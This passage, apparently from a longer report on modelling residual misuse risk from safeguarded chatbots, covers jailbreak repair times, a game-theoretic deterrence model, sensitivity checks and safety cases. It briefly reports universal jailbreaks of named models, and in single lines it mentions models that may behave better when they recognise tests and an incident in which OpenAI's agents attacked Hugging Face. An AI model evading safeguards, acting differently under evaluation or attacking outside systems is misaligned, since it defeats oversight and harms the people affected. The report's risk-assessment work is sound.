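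When new attacks keep appearing, it is therefore more useful to know how many are open today and how hard they are to find than to know that each will eventually be repaired. Doubling the defender's chance of finding each attack would halve the average number open, from 20 to 10. This would matter little to an attacker who can easily find one of the remaining ten, but it could stop one who has time for only a few tries.

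### When deterrence is worth its cost

A developer does not have to fix every weakness if searching for one is no longer worth the attacker's effort. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The developer first chooses how much to spend on finding weaknesses and how much on repairing them after someone exploits them. The attacker then decides how hard to search.

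Let m be the rate at which the developer finds a weakness and μ the rate at which it repairs one already in use, so that an exploited weakness lasts 1/μ on average. An attacker who puts in effort a finds the weakness at rate ra, and beats the developer to it with chance ra / (ra + m). If the weakness is worth v to him for each unit of time it lasts, and each unit of effort costs c, his expected profit is

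(v / μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca

The first small amount of effort is the most productive. It brings in vr / (mμ) per unit and costs c, so the attacker should not search at all if

m × μ ≥ vr / c

Doubling the speed of discovery therefore deters the attacker as much as doubling the speed of repair. The threshold for deterrence rises with the value of the target and falls with the cost of the search.

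Whether the developer should pay for deterrence is a separate question. In the paper's illustrative example, m and μ both start at 1, v is 4, r and c are both 1, and the developer loses 8 for each unit of time that a weakness is in use. Deterrence requires m × μ to reach 4. If raising m by one unit costs 1.5 and raising μ by one unit costs 2, the choices are:

| Plan | m | μ | Chance of exploitation | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
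|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing more | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Cheapest overall | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

The developer does best to accept some attacks. In this example, full deterrence is worth buying only if discovery costs no more than 1 per unit or repair costs no more than 0.25 per unit. If discovery costs at least 2 per unit and repair at least 6, the developer should spend nothing extra.

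The answer also depends on whose losses count. If including harm to the public raises the loss from 8 to 12 or more, deterrence becomes the cheapest plan at the original prices. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore choose too little protection for everyone else.

Faster repair can be valuable even when it does not prevent attacks. In another of the paper's examples, the chance of an attack is 58% whether a developer can invest in both discovery and repair or only in discovery. But the expected time that a weakness is in use drops from 0.58 to 0.25 when the developer can also invest in repair.

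Majumdar and Chavan did not fit the numbers to real attacks, so only the form of the trade-off is useful. The game suits an attacker who earns money while a weakness lasts, such as one who sells access to a jailbroken chatbot. It is much less suitable for someone who needs a single set of instructions and can keep them after the repair. It also assumes that the attacker sees the developer's spending, weighs profit against cost, and can put in as much effort as he likes, so it fits neither the ideological attacker nor the lone fraudster described earlier.

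### How long repairs take

There is little public evidence on repair times. Clymer and colleagues model a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours, but do not claim that real developers achieve this. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that developers set their own schedules and do not guarantee to act on reports. They want an independent organisation to publish how long each fix takes.

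In the best-documented recent case, Amazon researchers reported a way to get blocked cybersecurity help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and on 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic disabled the model for all users the same day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added new safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter aimed at the reported technique.

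Those 18 days are a poor estimate of repair time, because they include negotiations with the government and a review of the safeguards. They are also a poor estimate of exposure, because nobody could use the model while it was switched off. The case shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model within a day if it has to. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports Anthropic's claim that the new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and acknowledges that its safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous.

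Other accounts give even less information about how quickly defenders make repairs. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix a number of attacks, but gives no dates for the fixes. CybersecAsia reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours of testing, and that the next model, GPT-5.6, has additional detection systems. It does not report whether or when OpenAI repaired GPT-5.5.

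Some jailbreak reports may never reach the people who could act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of dangerous answers, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that most of these programmes impose strict secrecy. According to them, Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. The results of Peng and colleagues support this technical claim, but a developer can't apply even a fast method to a reported jailbreak if nobody reads the report.

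Repair time can have a large effect on the estimate. In the uplift example, suppose that two universal jailbreaks appear each year, at different times, and that everyone learns of them at once:

| Days each jailbreak stays open | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 18 | 0.24 |
| 90 | 0.45 |

A developer should record when somebody first used each jailbreak, when the developer noticed it, when it released a repair and when a new test confirmed that the repair worked. The risk model should include the time from first use to confirmed repair. The time from report to release is easier to measure, but it leaves out the period when attackers know about the weakness and the developer does not.

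## Check the estimate and use it in a deployment decision

Many inputs to a residual-risk estimate are partly guesswork, so a reviewer should test the estimate before a developer relies on it. The review has five parts:

1. Change each input on its own and see how far the result moves.
2. Change several inputs together.
3. Look for routes to harm that the model leaves out.
4. Compare the inputs with outside data.
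5. State what result would change the decision.

The developer should set its risk limit before anyone calculates the estimate. Otherwise, it can choose a limit that the estimate already meets.

### Change one input at a time

The worked example for the uplift model gave 0.184 successes a year with the safeguarded chatbot and 0.076 with no AI, an uplift of 0.108. Suppose the developer will release the chatbot only if the uplift is below 0.2. The table shows the effect of halving and doubling each input while holding the others fixed.

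| Input | Value in the example | Uplift if halved | Uplift if doubled | Uplift reaches 0.2 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 0.054 | 0.216 | 37 |
| Days of evasion per useful day | 2 | 0.242 | 0.022 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success with unsafeguarded AI | 1%, 5% and 15% | 0.016 | 0.292 | 1.5 times these values |
| Chance of success with no AI | 0.1%, 0.4% and 2% | 0.146 | 0.032 | Never |
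| Share of attackers who invest 270 days | 10% | 0.079 | 0.166 | 26% |

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the uplift. In the last row, 10% of all attackers move from 30-day projects to 270-day ones, which raises the uplift from 0.108 to 0.166, or by about 54%.

The success rate without AI cannot change this decision. Even if it were zero, the uplift would be 0.184, which is still under the limit. The reviewer should spend the available time on the other four inputs.

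A red team can measure the evasion time, and trials with harmless tasks can measure points on the two success curves. Nobody can measure the number of attempts directly, because police and ban records miss an unknown share of them. The share of very persistent attackers is almost as hard to measure. If five attackers in a random sample of 50 invested 270 days, the true share could be from about 3% to 22%, which implies an uplift between 0.07 and 0.18. Real records are not random samples, so the uncertainty is even larger.

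### Change several inputs together

Changing one input at a time hides the cases in which several guesses are wrong in the same direction. Here is the uplift for nine combinations of attempts and evasion time:

| Attempts a year | 4 days of evasion per useful day | 2 days | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.054 | 0.121 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.108 | 0.242 |
| 40 | 0.043 | 0.216 | 0.484 |

Three of the nine cases exceed the limit. If all nine are equally likely, the average uplift is 0.145, a third higher than the central estimate, because the high cases are further above that estimate than the low cases are below it. If 10% of attackers also move from 30-day to 270-day projects, the worst case rises from 0.484 to 0.69.

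The inputs may also be linked. For example, a public jailbreak cuts the evasion time and may attract more attackers. If quick evasion always came with many attempts, and slow evasion with few, only the three cases on the diagonal from 0.011 to 0.484 would be possible. Their average is 0.20, which is at the limit. A reviewer should ask which inputs share a cause, sample them together in the simulation, and report the share of runs that exceed the limit as well as the average.

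### Look for missing routes

An estimate that covers only attacks on a public chatbot leaves out people who can reach the same AI model another way. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. A red team that tested only the public version would have missed this route, although the number of chats does not show that anyone misused it.

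A gap in safeguards can matter even if few attackers can use it. If one attacker in twenty could work without safeguards, expected successes in the example would rise from 0.184 to 0.211 a year, and the uplift would rise by a quarter. The reviewer should list every group with access, including staff, contractors, resellers and specially approved customers, and check which safeguards are running for each.

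Safeguards also change after release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, repeatedly sends the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most scores were steady between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. This shows that a developer can't assume a launch-day measurement still holds, though the change probably helped legitimate users and doesn't show that the model became easier to misuse.

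### Compare the curves with the laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues is still the best outside check on the time-cost curves for laboratory work. In that trial, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In the later pooled analysis, AI made success on that sequence an estimated 1.3 times as likely, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

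The worked example assumed a much larger effect. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 2.35, the top of that range, for projects of every length, the unsafeguarded chatbot would add about 0.10 successes a year instead of 0.644. The safeguarded chatbot would add none, because the safeguards leave attackers only a third of their time for useful work and all of them would do better without it. If the curves are straight between the known points, the multiplier must exceed 3 for the safeguarded chatbot to help the 30-day attackers, 4 for the 90-day attackers and 5 for the 270-day attackers.

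But a developer should not replace the example's curves with the trial's results and declare the system safe. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The participants used models from mid-2025, had only four hours of training in using them, and could not study outside the sessions. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

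Some of the failures came from bad advice that newer models might not give. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with choosing the right DNA fragments from a set. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method. Since 12 people finished the task, the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, and a lack of practical skill may not have been the main obstacle, although it first appeared to be.

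Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If correct advice had brought all of them to the practical stage and 41% had succeeded there, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that future models could provide more uplift, but measuring it would require a new trial.

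The reanalysis supports a broader warning in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that biosecurity professionals may rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The paper argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial's low completion rates are evidence that even basic work is hard for beginners within eight weeks, but they are weak evidence about how someone would perform after a year of practice.

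For work at a computer, Zhang and colleagues found a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy, with a range from 2.6 to 6.9. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet. Accuracy on test problems is not the same as the chance of finishing a project, but the range includes the multipliers of 3 to 5 at which the safeguarded chatbot in the example starts to help, so a reviewer could not rule out uplift for a project that is mostly computer work.

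A more precise laboratory trial would have to be much larger. With a 6.6% success rate in the internet group, researchers would need over 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. METR (2026), an AI testing organisation that took part in the original trial, reports that it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Finding people who can run such a study is harder than paying for it. Most of the original cost was fixed, so testing an extra AI model on the same participants would be fairly cheap.

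### Check the experts

Without a trial, the estimate depends on what experts believe. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues break down the predictions that 77 people made about the laboratory trial mentioned earlier. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
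|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, although they know laboratory work best. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on which quantity the model uses. The virologists' two medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, the same as the later pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A reviewer should therefore check experts' record on the quantity they are estimating, and include some skilled forecasters alongside the specialists.

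The forecasters disagreed far more about harm outside the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%. The middle half of the answers therefore covered a 200-fold range, much wider than any in the sensitivity tables.

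Learning the trial's results moved these estimates only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. This is reasonable, since novices' laboratory skills are only one factor in whether an outbreak happens. For the same reason, a trial of one step cannot validate a whole risk estimate.

### Decide what would change the decision

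The developer can use the last column of the first sensitivity table as a list of warning signs. It should restrict the chatbot or strengthen its safeguards if continued red-teaming brings the evasion time below 1.2 days per useful day, or if the police or other developers find evidence of more than 37 attempts a year. Each threshold assumes that only that input changes, so smaller changes in both could together push the estimate over the limit.

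New evidence often arrives too late for a release decision. METR points out that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that developers launched four leading models while the laboratory trial was running. It proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. This suits closed systems but not published weights, because it relies on the developer being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result. Even for a closed system, the risk in the meantime has to be tolerable.

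A developer also needs an earlier warning sign for starting work on safeguards. METR says that recent filters for chemical and biological weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a developer started building filters only after a trial showed AI tripling novices' success, it would have to delay the release or accept the risk for those months. The developer could instead start when a cheaper test first suggests a substantial effect, and require the finished filters when a trial confirms it.

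### Put the estimate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Clymer and colleagues arrange theirs under four main claims:

| Claim | What the developer argues | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The AI system does not raise a class of risk above a threshold, T | The three claims below |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along one particular route to harm | Expert assessment of capability tests |
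| C2 | With the safeguards in place and the developer's policies followed, risk from that route stays below T | Red-team results, the uplift model and the promise to respond within a month |
| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place or improve | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

The residual-risk estimate belongs under C2 and depends on several smaller claims. The requests and the testers must meet the standards described earlier, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released system. The time added for bans and the inputs to the uplift model must be cautious estimates. The developer must also show that risk would stay below T while it responded to a sudden failure of the safeguards.

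Most of these claims have some evidence from testing or from the way the developer recruits and pays its red team. But the claim that the uplift model is cautious is supported only by expert assessment of its assumptions and inputs. Given how the forecasts of the laboratory trial turned out, a reviewer should accept this claim only after asking who the experts were, how much they disagreed and whether anyone has checked their earlier estimates.

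The reviewer must also find out whether T limits total residual risk or only the increase in risk. Clymer and colleagues word the main claim both ways, saying that the AI system does not "pose" risk above the threshold and that it does not "increase" risk above it. Their uplift model calculates the increase. With T at 0.15 successes a year, the worked example passes if T limits uplift, which is 0.108, and fails if T limits total residual risk, which is 0.184.

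Another supporting claim is that the AI system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. This argument needs fresh evidence for each new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned AI that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model refused misuse requests more often in tests than in ordinary use, the measured evasion time would be too long.

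As the contractor gap shows, a promise to keep filters running is poor evidence that they are running everywhere. To support C3, a safety case should therefore include logs or regular checks for each group of users. C1 needs similar care because, even if the estimate under C2 is correct, the main claim can be false if the AI system also helps skilled people or helps novices along a second route.

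### What developers and the law disclose

In 2026, developers published a lot about what their models can do. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several new tests from OpenAI's November document. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses the results of 21 unpublished experiments will support. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can complete alone. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, lists eight biological and chemical capability tests, followed by safeguards that include access based on trust. Such tests help experts estimate the success curve for the system without safeguards. They don't measure how many attackers there will be, how much time those attackers will spend, or how much of it they will lose to safeguards.

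Developers have also begun to use structured arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 report presents its analysis of misaligned AI as a series of claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. These changes followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and they mainly concern whether OpenAI can trust and contain its own models. The same format would work for arguments about misuse.

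No developer appears to publish a budgeted attacker model for a system it has released, estimating how many attackers to expect, how much time and money they will spend, and how much harm will remain. The nearest public example is the model for a hypothetical developer in the paper by Clymer and colleagues. Companies may have such models privately, and some details could help attackers. But a developer could publish the residual risk, its range and the inputs that matter most without describing any weaknesses.

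The law requires less than this. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, described as those that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic but not what probability of it is acceptable. If a developer's chatbot were expected to add one such catastrophe every nine years, as the uplift of 0.108 would imply, the developer could not tell from the definition whether its safeguards were sufficient. The EU's code of practice calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling but, as noted earlier, experts do not agree on what that is.

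Companies' own limits are also hard to compare. In the safety policies that Anterola and colleagues examined, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much additional harm is expected compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, without any such comparison, and Anthropic's policy from February 2026 has no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Only Google DeepMind's policy requires something like an uplift estimate, and it does not define "severe scale" with a number.

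### Do uncertain numbers help?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues for publishing even rough estimates. Most companies' policies require safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Without an estimate of risk, nobody can tell how much those safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Specific numbers also let experts find exactly where they disagree, whereas two people who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that their estimates differ a hundredfold. The paper notes that nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment for similar reasons.

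The opposing worry is false precision. A figure such as 0.108 looks like a measurement, although it combines a few red-team results with guesses about people nobody has observed. Readers may remember the number and forget its range. A developer under pressure to release can also adjust several unmeasurable inputs slightly until the result falls below the limit. Caution can bias the estimate upward. If an analyst multiplies four inputs and sets each 50% too high, the estimate is about five times too high.

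The evidence gives each side some support. Forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together once they had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts, as supporters of published numbers would hope. This does not show that the forecasts became more accurate, because some people may have just moved towards the group. In the cybercrime study, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The numbers are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, where developers need them most. Even the paper that argues for publishing them advises against basing decisions on its exact figures.

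Developers should still make the calculation, because a decision to release a system implies a judgement about its risk even if nobody writes it down. They should not treat a single figure as a pass mark. If the uplift is below the limit for nearly all plausible inputs, the estimate is good support for release even though the exact uplift is unknown. In the nine-case example, a third of the cases exceed the limit, so the estimate cannot justify release on its own. The developer should then measure the evasion time more precisely, strengthen the safeguards, or begin with a small group of vetted users. Whatever it chooses, it should publish the range and the conditions that would change its decision, so that outsiders can challenge the inputs.
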